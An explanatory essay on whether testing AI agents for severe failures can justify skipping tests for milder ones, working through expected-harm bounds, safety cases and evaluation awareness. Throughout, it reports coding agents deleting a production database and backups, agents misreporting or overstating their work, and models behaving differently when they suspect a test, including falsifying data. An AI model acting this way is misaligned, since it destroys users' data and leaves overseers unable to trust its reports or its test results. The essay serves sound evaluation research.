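# Whether testing AI for severe failures can justify not testing for milder ones

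## What severe-case evaluations test and why milder tests get dropped

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their own systems, and outside organisations also run some evaluations. Evaluators don't have time to test for everything that could go wrong, so they often begin with the worst outcomes they can think of, such as help with building a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. A severe-case evaluation tests for the worst failure that evaluators considered in some class. They often don't test separately for milder failures in the same class.

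Evaluators sometimes leave out milder tests because they run out of time or money. They may also argue that if the worst case is under control, the lesser cases must be too, so testing them separately would reveal nothing new. This is a bounding argument. It is plausible and can be correct, but it depends on an assumption about the system, while a decision based on limited time or money does not.

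### A coding agent and how it can fail

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its source code and business records. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to read files and run commands over many steps. The distinct ways it can go wrong are called failure modes, and there are many. It might destroy the production database, which holds the live data the business depends on. It might edit the wrong file, or report that a test passed when it never ran the test.

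On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, and customers lost reservations. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, relies mostly on the founder's account and reports that the agent had encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting what it took to be test storage. The provider's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A three-month-old backup survived, and the founder spent hours with customers rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

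A failure's severity is how much harm it does when it happens, which is separate from its frequency. With coding agents, mild failures are far more common than severe ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions and 16,118 episodes of misalignment between agent and developer. In 90.50% of the episodes, the harm was extra effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system.

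False reports are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real sessions with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent announced a fix for missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors because the agent's routine was discarding every command it was supposed to run. Many false claims are less blatant than an invented test result. Among 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. Sorting out an admitted problem took 4.3 further user turns on average. That figure leaves out the false claims that nobody noticed, which may well do more harm. *Multi-step SWE*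 (2026) reports similar results from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. In 52% of the steps that agents failed, the final report called the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.

Expected harm puts severity and frequency together. Safety standards, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out, define risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each failure's frequency by its harm and add up the results:

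E = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₙhₙ

Here f is how often a failure mode occurs per task and h is the harm it does each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent destroys the database once in 100,000 tasks at a cost of $1 million, files a false test report once in ten tasks at a cost of $15, and edits the wrong file once in fifty tasks at a cost of $50. On average, destroying the database then costs $10 per task, false reports cost $1.50 and wrong edits cost $1, so destroying the database accounts for four fifths of the total. If it happened only once in a million tasks, its share would fall below a third, even though each occurrence would still cost $1 million.

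### What the severe test measures

A severe-case evaluation can measure what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) bases a different kind of argument on each. An inability argument is that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers support it by showing that the model fails at stand-in tasks even after extra training on them. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances.

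An inability argument may be available for biological weapons, but any coding agent with the right credentials can delete a database, so its evaluation has to measure its propensity to do so. Evaluators might copy the company's systems into an isolated environment and give the agent a routine task, along with credentials powerful enough to wipe the data. They would then plant an obstacle like the credential mismatch at PocketOS, run the scenario hundreds of times and count the deletions. The obstacle matters because deletions may be too rare in ordinary work for a test to catch.

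Evaluators can also test the safeguards, meaning anything that prevents a failure or limits its harm, such as training, command filters, monitoring or human review. PocketOS lacked two ordinary ones: a confirmation step before deletion and recent backups on separate storage. Clymer and colleagues describe "control arguments", which rest on such safeguards. These arguments are conservative, meaning they err towards overstating the risk, because they start from the assumption that some models and users will try their best strategy for causing a catastrophe.

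Developers can assemble such results into a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will operate. A safety case needs an objective, and in the paper's sketch the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. A safety case could fully meet that objective without establishing how often the system files a false report.

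To close that gap without more testing, a developer would need a bounding case, a case whose result is meant to be at least as bad as that of every other case in its class. Here the class might be all the damage the agent can do to the company's code and records, with the loss of the database as the bounding case. The bounding argument would then be that a good result on database deletion makes separate tests for wrong edits and false test reports unnecessary. That argument needs several premises, none of which follows from the fact that losing a database is worse than editing the wrong file.

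### The case for leaving milder tests out

Testing an agent is expensive because each trial is a long task rather than a single answer. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials across 9 models and 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a trial, but costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of up to $2,829 for one agent's pass through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, and over $2,200 for a pass through SWE-bench Multimodal with the most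 expensive model. A development cycle can involve dozens of such passes.

Most of these prices cover only one attempt at each task, and agents' results vary between attempts. Hugging Face cites a benchmark on which success can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight. Eight runs would raise Kapoor and Stroebl's $40,000 to about $320,000. Testing only a representative subset of tasks cuts the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 on older benchmarks with fixed questions, with little change to the ranking of models, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agents. Evaluators therefore leave gaps even in their main tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that current data lack many combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and attributes this to the expense.

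Evaluations also require expert time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an outside audit of an AI company might cost $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance, $1 million or more for moderate assurance, and several million a year for continuous assurance. Reviewing a single severe risk can take weeks. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent a draft report on the risk of sabotage by one model to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went to publication review on March 4, after METR had asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

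Other testers get less time than that. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had only days to test before a release, down from weeks. Researchers often share one access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap.

There is a statistical reason to concentrate a budget this tight on few failure modes. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Three thousand clean trials of the database scenario therefore rule out failure rates above roughly one in a thousand. If the same three thousand trials are split evenly across ten failure modes, a clean result for each rules out only rates above roughly one in a hundred, and a failure that could end the company calls for a tighter limit than that.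 Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators accept lower probabilities for more extreme harms, citing aviation, where the acceptable likelihood of an event already falls as its severity rises.

Irreversibility is another argument for putting severe failures first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among large AI developers, lists speed and irreversibility among the features that qualify a risk for special treatment, because such harms typically give little warning before they occur in full. Mild failures do give warning. A company whose agent files false test reports will eventually run into broken software, complain, and get a fix or change supplier, whereas a company that loses its database discovers the problem too late to prevent the damage. On this view, ordinary use will reveal mild failures, so the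 limited testing time before release should go to failures that are too harmful to discover through use.

This case may well be decisive for a team with four days before a release, but it is weaker as an argument for a general policy. Users are poor testers. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, only 9.33% of the episodes reached a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those took explicit pushback from the developer. Some milder tests also take little effort. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without having run any. Evaluators could apply a similar check to existing transcripts from a severe-case evaluation, provided the scenario gave the agent work to report on.

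The same project staged tasks with a tempting shortcut and found that most of the 14 agent set-ups never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 12 runs. Yang and colleagues' much higher figure of 37.24% measures something far broader, since it counts any unsupported claim in real work. A company could not infer its own agent's rate from either result.

### Scope, priority and coverage

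An evaluation plan with no test for false reports could reflect any of several decisions, and from the outside they look the same.

Evaluators may skip a milder test because they ruled the harm out of scope. METR notes that Anthropic's sabotage report is not meant to cover other possible negative impacts of advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues treat scoping as part of planning risk management, before anyone analyses or evaluates a risk. Leaving false reports out of scope implies nothing about how often agents file them, so critics can object that the scope is too narrow, but they can't refute the decision with data on false reports.

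Evaluators may instead have given the harm lower priority. They accept that false reports matter and that they haven't tested for them, but think their time does more good elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum reasons this way when it says that sorting risks by severity and scale lets organisations match resources to likelihood and impact. It adds that many developers keep broader policies for the remaining risks. In this case the expected-harm calculation is relevant, and better figures on frequency could change the decision.

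Only a claim of coverage is a bounding argument. The claim is that the database test has already settled the question of false reports, so a separate test for them would be redundant.

Asking evaluators what they would do with twice the budget can show why they don't test for false reports. Those who had given these tests a lower priority would now run them. Those who had ruled them out of scope might hand them to another team. Those who think severe-case tests already cover false reports would still see no point in testing for them separately.

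People who did not produce a result can easily confuse the decisions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's model was very low but not negligible. A company choosing a coding agent might take this to mean that the model is well behaved in general, which neither organisation claimed. According to the same review, the model often seemed to rationalise incomplete solutions, for instance by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". The company would need a separate reason to think that a good result on catastrophic risk means it can trust the agent's progress reports.

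## The bounding argument, premise by premise

A company might skip testing its coding agent for wrong edits and false reports because the agent "did well" on database deletion. "Did well" could mean that the agent never deleted the database in testing, that the company worked out it could survive a deletion, or that the company assumed the worst without testing and installed the protections it would want for an agent that deletes databases. Each meaning supports a different form of the bounding argument.

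### Three forms

In the absence form, evaluators look for the severe failure and don't find it. They might run the database scenario 3,000 times, see no deletions, and conclude that they can trust the agent with lesser matters too. They reason that an agent careful enough to leave the database alone under pressure is probably careful in general.

In the consequence form, evaluators assume that the severe failure happens and work out the result. The company might deliberately wipe a copy of its database, restore it from backup, and find that the loss would set it back half a day. If it can tolerate losing the database, it can presumably tolerate a wrong edit. Engineers of critical systems plan for worst cases in a similar way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how they define "justified worst-case events that bound the space", such as the largest credible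 tsunami or the biggest projectile that could hit a reactor building. Engineers call these design basis events, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant raised doubts about relying on them.

In the safeguard form, the company doesn't test the agent. It treats the agent as if it would delete the database given the chance, so it withholds the most powerful credentials, requires a person to approve destructive commands and keeps backups on separate storage. Because these precautions are designed for the worst case, the company sees no need to find out how often the agent does something less bad. It may be able to afford them even if it can't afford thousands of trials.

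### Five premises

The three forms draw on five premises:

1. The result for the severe case is sound.
2. No failure in the class does more harm than the severe case.
3. The frequency of the whole class has a known limit.
4. Whatever prevents or contains the severe failure also works on the milder ones.
5. There is a way to rank the harms.

| Premise | Absence form | Consequence form | Safeguard form |
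|---|---|---|---|
| Sound result | Yes | Yes, for the analysis of the damage | No, since there is no test result |
| Nothing worse in the class | Yes | Yes | Yes, or the protections may be too weak |
| Limit on total frequency | Yes | Yes, unless the claim concerns only a single failure | Yes, for whatever gets past the protections |
| Protection carries over | Only if this is the reason for expecting few milder failures | Only if a safeguard is what makes the severe case tolerable | Yes |
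| Harms have a ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a test with no failures supports a claim about the system only under certain assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of software that acts only on demand, as a reactor's protection system does. If it handles 4,602 test demands without failing, engineers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. But the tests have to sample demands as they arise in real use, and the check on each response has to be right every time. Checking for a deleted database is easy because the data is either there or it isn't. If a check for a subtler failure catches only half the cases, 3,000 clean trials rule out only rates above one in 500, whereas a perfect check would rule out rates above one in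 1,000.

A clean result is harder to interpret when the test measures capability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) establish only lower bounds on what a system can do. Testers who fail to draw out a capability often can't tell whether the system lacks it or their method was wrong.

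The premise that nothing in the class is worse than the severe case requires some knowledge of what the class contains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar worry about design basis events. Even a reactor faces several kinds of threat, such as earthquakes, floods and projectiles, and it may be difficult to list enough of them for AI. Losing the database may just be the worst failure the company thought of. An agent with the same credentials could publish customer records, or corrupt a few entries a day until every backup contained the errors, and either might be worse.

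Safeguards complicate this premise, because a safeguard that makes the severe failure tolerable may also mean that it is no longer the worst failure in its class. Once the company has good backups, a deletion sets it back half a day, while a false test report that sends broken software to customers may do much more damage.

Frequency matters because a company that could easily survive restoring a database once might not survive restoring it every day. The consequence form needs a limit on frequency to support any conclusion about total harm, but not to show that no single failure will be ruinous. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when everyday AI repeats them on a vast scale.

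Whether a safeguard against severe failures also protects against milder ones depends on how it works. A confirmation step stops a deletion by intercepting the command, but a false report involves no command to intercept. Backups can undo a wrong edit if someone notices it while a clean copy still exists. The agent's own limitations can also prevent a severe failure, but they may make milder failures more likely. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something people did want. An inability argument, which relies on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, addresses hazards of competence, but the same weakness could easily produce more botched work.

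Evaluators using the absence form may have no figure for the frequency of the whole class. They can try to infer one by assuming that whatever kept the agent from deleting the database also keeps it from misreporting tests. That may be true of some agents, but it is an empirical claim about how the two behaviours are related, and a count of deletions measures only one of them.

The company can rank its failures by putting a dollar figure on each, but it is harder to say whether AI harms in general can be ranked this way.

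### The bound that follows

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) would let developers leave a known risk out of an assessment only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and only if the developers document their reasons. By that standard, even a developer that has a worse risk under control would need to show that the harm from milder failures is small, which requires an upper limit on expected harm.

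The premises about severity and frequency do provide one. Take the formula for expected harm, E = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₙhₙ, and suppose that no failure in the class does more harm than H. Replacing every h with H can only raise the total, so

E ≤ f₁H + f₂H + … + fₙH = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)H

If the frequencies add up to at most F, then

E ≤ F × H

This bound is valid however the failures are related. Protection against severe failures doesn't have to carry over to milder ones, because F counts whatever gets through. But harm has to be measured in a common unit, such as dollars, and not just ranked. The evidence for F and H also has to be sound.

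A severe-case test measures at best f₁, the frequency of the severe failure, rather than F. Since none of the other terms in the sum can be negative, f₁h₁ is a lower bound on expected harm, but the company was looking for an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem in AI risk models. Safety assurance requires upper bounds on risk, but many current methods may in effect give lower bounds because modellers can cover only some of the possible scenarios.

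Milder failures can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, using new invented numbers, that losing the database costs $10 million and happens once in 10 million tasks, an average of $1 a task. Suppose also that a false test report lets a serious bug reach customers once in 1,000 tasks and that this costs $5,000 each time, an average of $5 a task. Expected harm is then $6 a task, five sixths of it from the milder failure. If the company had measured only deletions and assumed the result covered the whole class, it would have estimated expected harm at $1 a task.

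To apply the valid bound, the company takes H as $10 million and F as the sum of the two frequencies, 0.0010001, which gives about $10,000 a task. The bound holds, but it is more than 1,600 times the expected harm. The company would be budgeting for losses of up to $10 million over a thousand tasks when it should expect to lose about $6,000, and almost any agent would look too dangerous to use.

The company also couldn't have calculated this bound from its database test, because most of F comes from false reports. Even a test of 3,000 ordinary tasks would have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one of these failures, if the company had checked every report properly. Checking the same tasks only for deletions would almost certainly have found nothing.

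The rare failure is much harder to measure. By the 3/n rule, confirming that deletions happen no more than once in 10 million tasks would take about 30 million clean trials. Other industries set even stricter limits. Campos and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bishop and colleagues, citing Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), doubt that anyone could ever convincingly claim high confidence that a system meets the levels some industries demand.

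### Safe bounds and informative bounds

An upper bound is safe if the true value never exceeds it, and informative if it is close enough to the true value to help with a decision. The $10,000 figure is safe but gives the company almost no information. The $1 figure looks informative but isn't an upper bound.

The company could try to tighten the bound by reducing F. If H is $10 million, a bound of $10 a task requires the agent to fail no more than once in a million tasks, counting even trivial failures in the class. Confirming that rate would take about three million trials without a failure, which would cost about $6 million at the roughly $2 a trial that Kapoor and Stroebl paid. Current agents would not pass this test anyway. If the class included every false or unsupported claim, and the agent filed one report per task with Yang and colleagues' rate of 37.24%, the bound would be at least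 $3.7 million a task.

Reducing H works much better in this example. Suppose the company improves its backups until losing the database costs only $2,000. The costliest failure is then the false report, at $5,000, and the bound falls to about $5 a task, almost exactly the true figure. The consequence form is most useful here because it has closed most of the gap between the worst failure and the typical one. But the company still needs to know F, and its bounding case is now the false report, which it had hoped not to test for.

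The company could also divide the class into bands of severity and bound each band separately. In the original example, failures costing up to $5,000 happen once in 1,000 tasks and failures costing up to $10 million happen once in 10 million. The two bands contribute $5 and $1, which add up to the correct $6. Wisakanto and colleagues base their assessment method on such bands, with six levels of severity and a separate scale for likelihood, because exact probabilities would give a false impression of precision. This option also requires a frequency for the milder band, so the company has to test for milder failures or find the figure some other way.

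How loose the bound can be depends on what the company uses it for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound or a rough sense of direction may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first. If the $10,000 bound were below the company's threshold, its looseness would not matter.

A loose bound can lead a company to choose the more harmful of two agents. Suppose a second agent deletes the database as rarely as the first, and its only other failure is a formatting mistake that happens once in 500 tasks and costs $1 to fix. Its expected harm is about $1 a task, a sixth of the first agent's, but its bound is about $20,000, twice the first agent's. A company that chose the agent with the lower bound would choose the first.

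### How conservative steps can combine into a conclusion that isn't

Evaluators who know that their figures are uncertain often try to compensate by making each one worse than they believe it to be, but the total can still be too low. Suppose the company doubles its estimate of how often the agent deletes the database, to once in 5 million tasks, and doubles its estimate of the cost, to $20 million. Its estimate of expected harm rises from $1 to $4 a task. The true figure is $6, so the company still underestimates the risk from the agent by a third, because it has left out the harm from false reports.

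The literature on dependability, which studies how far people can justifiably rely on a system, contains less obvious examples. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, report that in their experience conservative values at one stage of an analysis don't necessarily lead to conservative values at later stages.

One case comes from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues recall that some experts reasoned roughly that they were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so claiming only one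 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat that figure as true in the rest of the safety case. Later testing under realistic conditions did support one in 1,000 with high confidence.

The claim held up, but the reasoning behind it needs more confidence than it might seem to. Suppose that an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is no more than y, and won't say anything further. The most pessimistic reading of this has two parts. If the expert is right, the probability of failure is exactly y, the highest value allowed. If the expert is wrong, which has probability x, the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then at most

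y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The doubt x and the claimed failure rate y have equal weight in the formula, but in practice x is usually much larger. An expert who claims a failure rate below one in 10,000 has to be 99.91% confident of it to support a safe claim of one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues also give an informal version of the argument, in which someone is 99% confident of a failure rate below one in 100,000 and therefore feels certain that it is below one in 1,000, a claim a hundred times weaker. But the formula gives a worst case of about one in 100, ten times higher than the weaker claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

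Few systems fail every time, as this worst case assumes, but doubt can have a large effect under milder assumptions too. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands. Their judgements still implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they gave a small chance to much worse performance.

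Testing reduces the doubt, but it also changes which assumption is the most pessimistic. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.0005. Before any test, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system always fails, which gives an overall probability of about 0.0105. If the system then passes one test, it can't be a system that always fails, so the estimate drops to 0.0005. The expert updated correctly, but the assumption they started with is no longer the most pessimistic one.

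But 0.0005 is too low. Bishop and colleagues show that a successful test changes which starting belief is the most pessimistic. In this case it becomes a 1% chance that the system fails about half the time, since such a system could easily have passed once. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.003, six times the expert's estimate. The first trial would expose an agent that deleted the database in every run, but an agent that deleted it in one run out of a hundred could get through dozens of trials.

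More testing closes most of the gap. The worst-case probability falls to 0.000573 after 50 clean tests and 0.000504 after 1,000, but it can never fall below 0.0005 unless the expert says more about the original belief. One way is to assign some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could plausibly do this for a very simple system that has had some formal verification. Doing so for an AI agent would be hard to defend.

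They also warn that an assumption that is conservative for one measure will generally not be conservative for another, which is a problem for bounding arguments because they often start from one measure and end with another. Using every trial to test for database deletion is cautious when estimating how likely the company is to lose its data, but when estimating expected harm, it leaves the failure that contributes most to that harm unmeasured.

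Conservative figures can also produce an overly optimistic estimate when evaluators multiply them. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one bad action in 200, and that the company cautiously assumes they each miss one in 100. If it also assumes they fail independently, it will estimate that both miss the same action once in 10,000 times. But if they have the same blind spot, both miss one in 200, which is fifty times worse than the estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume independence, even between components that separate teams developed. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, rarely with good reason. Checking this assumption quickly becomes laborious, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related and a model with ten has forty-five. In the company's case, two reviewers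 might share a blind spot because both read the agent's summary and never open its command log, so they miss the same false reports.

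## Severe outcomes, severe test conditions and hard tasks

When evaluators call a test severe or worst-case, they may mean that the failure would do great harm, that the test conditions make failure more likely, or that the task requires a lot of skill. For the company's coding agent, losing the database is a worse outcome than making a wrong edit. A credential mismatch, administrator rights and a close deadline are harsher conditions than a routine request. Corrupting every backup without setting off an alarm is a harder task than deleting a table.

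Severe harm, severe conditions and hard tasks often occur separately. The PocketOS agent did severe damage during routine work with a single command that took no skill to issue. An agent that proves a difficult theorem shows great skill without endangering anyone.

A good test result on a severe failure isn't by itself evidence that an agent will avoid milder ones. An agent trained heavily against running destructive commands might still file false reports every week. Good behavior under harsh test conditions, however, can be evidence of good behavior under gentler ones. Failure at an easy task can also be evidence that the agent can't do a harder one.

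### Harsher conditions, same failure

Suppose the company runs its database scenario 3,000 times under the harshest conditions it can devise and sees no deletions. This puts an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the deletion rate under those conditions. The company can apply the same limit to ordinary work if the response is monotonic, meaning that harsher conditions never make the failure less likely. If p(c) is the probability of a deletion under conditions c, this requires p(gentle) ≤ p(harsh).

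Sometimes this is true by definition. The chance of at least one deletion in a hundred attempts can't be lower than the chance of a deletion on the first attempt, because the first attempt is one of the hundred. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of causing a deletion, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For that to be below 1%, p must be below about one in 10,000.

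The same reasoning applies to an ideal attacker. Someone with the company's source code and passwords can do anything that someone with only the passwords can do, so a defence that stops every attack by the first person also stops every attack by the second. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message even though they don't think this is usually true. A method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when there is less eavesdropping, but a method that works with less eavesdropping may fail with more. Real testers aren't ideal attackers, though, and may miss an attack that a less well-equipped person would find.

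The essay separates this from cases where something is looking for a weakness. A flaw's frequency matters when nobody is looking for it, but an attacker will use even a rare flaw, so its existence then matters more than its rarity. A red team might trick the coding agent into deleting the database in 30% of runs while the rate in ordinary work is one in 100,000. If harsher conditions never lower the failure rate, 30% is an upper bound on the ordinary rate, but a very loose one. Harsh tests are therefore most useful to the company when the agent passes them.

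Even so, an agent that behaves safely with more access might not behave safely with less. Administrator rights let an agent do more damage, but they also remove obstacles that it might otherwise try to get around. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch when it deleted the data, so an agent with working credentials might have been safer.

Harsh conditions can also end a test early. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The institute confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so a more provocative task could produce less sabotage just because it produces more refusals.

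Even if harsher conditions never make a failure less likely, that pattern is established only for the failure that evaluators measured. A credential mismatch may tempt the agent to delete things but give it no tests to run and no results to misreport, so the scenario could be a much harsher check for deletion than for false reports, which it would barely probe.

### Extreme scenarios that look like tests

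A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes tests using three families of extreme scenarios, designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model behaved almost perfectly, but it often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. It added that a poor result would still have been concerning.

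High stakes can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues separate test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking tool outputs, from awareness caused by the task itself. They built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant and ran ordinary tasks through it. When they asked models to distinguish these runs from records of real use, most did worse than chance and the best reached 62% accuracy. The models were much more accurate on the sabotage scenarios, often reasoning that the situations were unusually sensitive. The researchers think this may be somewhat unavoidable, since many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.

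Other studies support this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that, in models with publicly available parameters, awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that its edge cases naturally score lower on plausibility, but describes them as essential for testing. Making the database scenario more extreme may therefore make it less convincing.

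The effect of awareness on behaviour is less clear. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says a model might hide dangerous skills in a capability test, or appear more honest and cooperative than usual in a propensity test. There is some evidence for the second. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes a description of an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness. The model became modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions, and the effects on other evaluations were limited. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would have the same suspicion in real use.

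The evidence from later Anthropic models is mixed. Anthropic reports hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 that appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour, but also that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models. Evaluators can't assume that better models will stop noticing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that their internal ability to distinguish tests from real use grew with size.

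Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini doesn't always behave better when it suspects a test, so the failure rate in a test can't be assumed to be a lower bound on the rate in real use. The researchers used three sets of scenarios, including one in which the model could blackmail an executive and one in which it could cheat at guessing a number. Gemini acted unethically less often when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation. In one run, it called the setting a classic AI ethics test, then an incredibly clever puzzle, and still falsified the data.

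The researchers conclude that such tests often don't provide even an upper or a lower bound on misbehaviour in real use. They found an association between the model's beliefs and its behaviour, but don't claim to have shown that the beliefs caused the behaviour. If they did cause it, the measured rate would depend on how many runs the model believed were real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent deletes the database in 2% of the runs it believes are real, 10% of those it takes for puzzles and none of those it takes for safety tests. If it believes 30% of the runs are real and takes the rest for safety tests, evaluators measure 0.6%. If it believes 60% are real and takes the rest for puzzles, they measure 5.2%. The rate in real use is 2%, so the first figure is too low and the second is too high.

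Evaluators can try to make severe tests more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes audits in which one AI model simulates the user and the environment for another. When the simulating model repeatedly criticised and revised its own messages, the share of audits judged more realistic than a real session rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also voiced suspicion less often. A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

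Milder failures are easier to test realistically, because evaluators can start from real work. Few companies have real sessions that are about to end in a severe failure, such as the loss of a database. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked, and continues existing sessions instead of inventing new ones. The researchers compare each continuation with its source session to check whether the audit made it less realistic. They included sessions with misbehaviour among the real ones used for comparison, so that misbehaviour would not give an audit away.

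The company could check for monotonicity by running its scenario at several levels of pressure. If it saw 40 deletions in 1,000 mild runs and 10 in 1,000 extreme ones, it would know not to rely on the extreme result. But if it saw none at any level, it couldn't tell which level was riskiest, and it would need enough runs at each level to support a separate upper limit on the deletion rate.

### Skill and inability arguments

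When evaluators test a model's skill, they infer that if it can't do the easier parts of a harmful task, it can't do the whole task. Google DeepMind has made this argument about its own models.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways a model could help someone do unacceptable harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It then evaluates at least those that require the least sophisticated skills. In the paper's example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

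Nobody can run that attack as a test, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for similar skills. For example, the model might have to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The developer sets a pass mark by measuring how well people at different skill levels do on the same exercises. If the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that this route to harm is closed and presumes that harder routes are closed too.

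A single capability test meant to cover a class of harms should target the least demanding harm in that class, although "worst case first" might suggest the opposite. A model that can't bring down a power grid may still be very good at writing fraudulent emails, so failing at the most demanding attack doesn't show that it would fail at easier ones.

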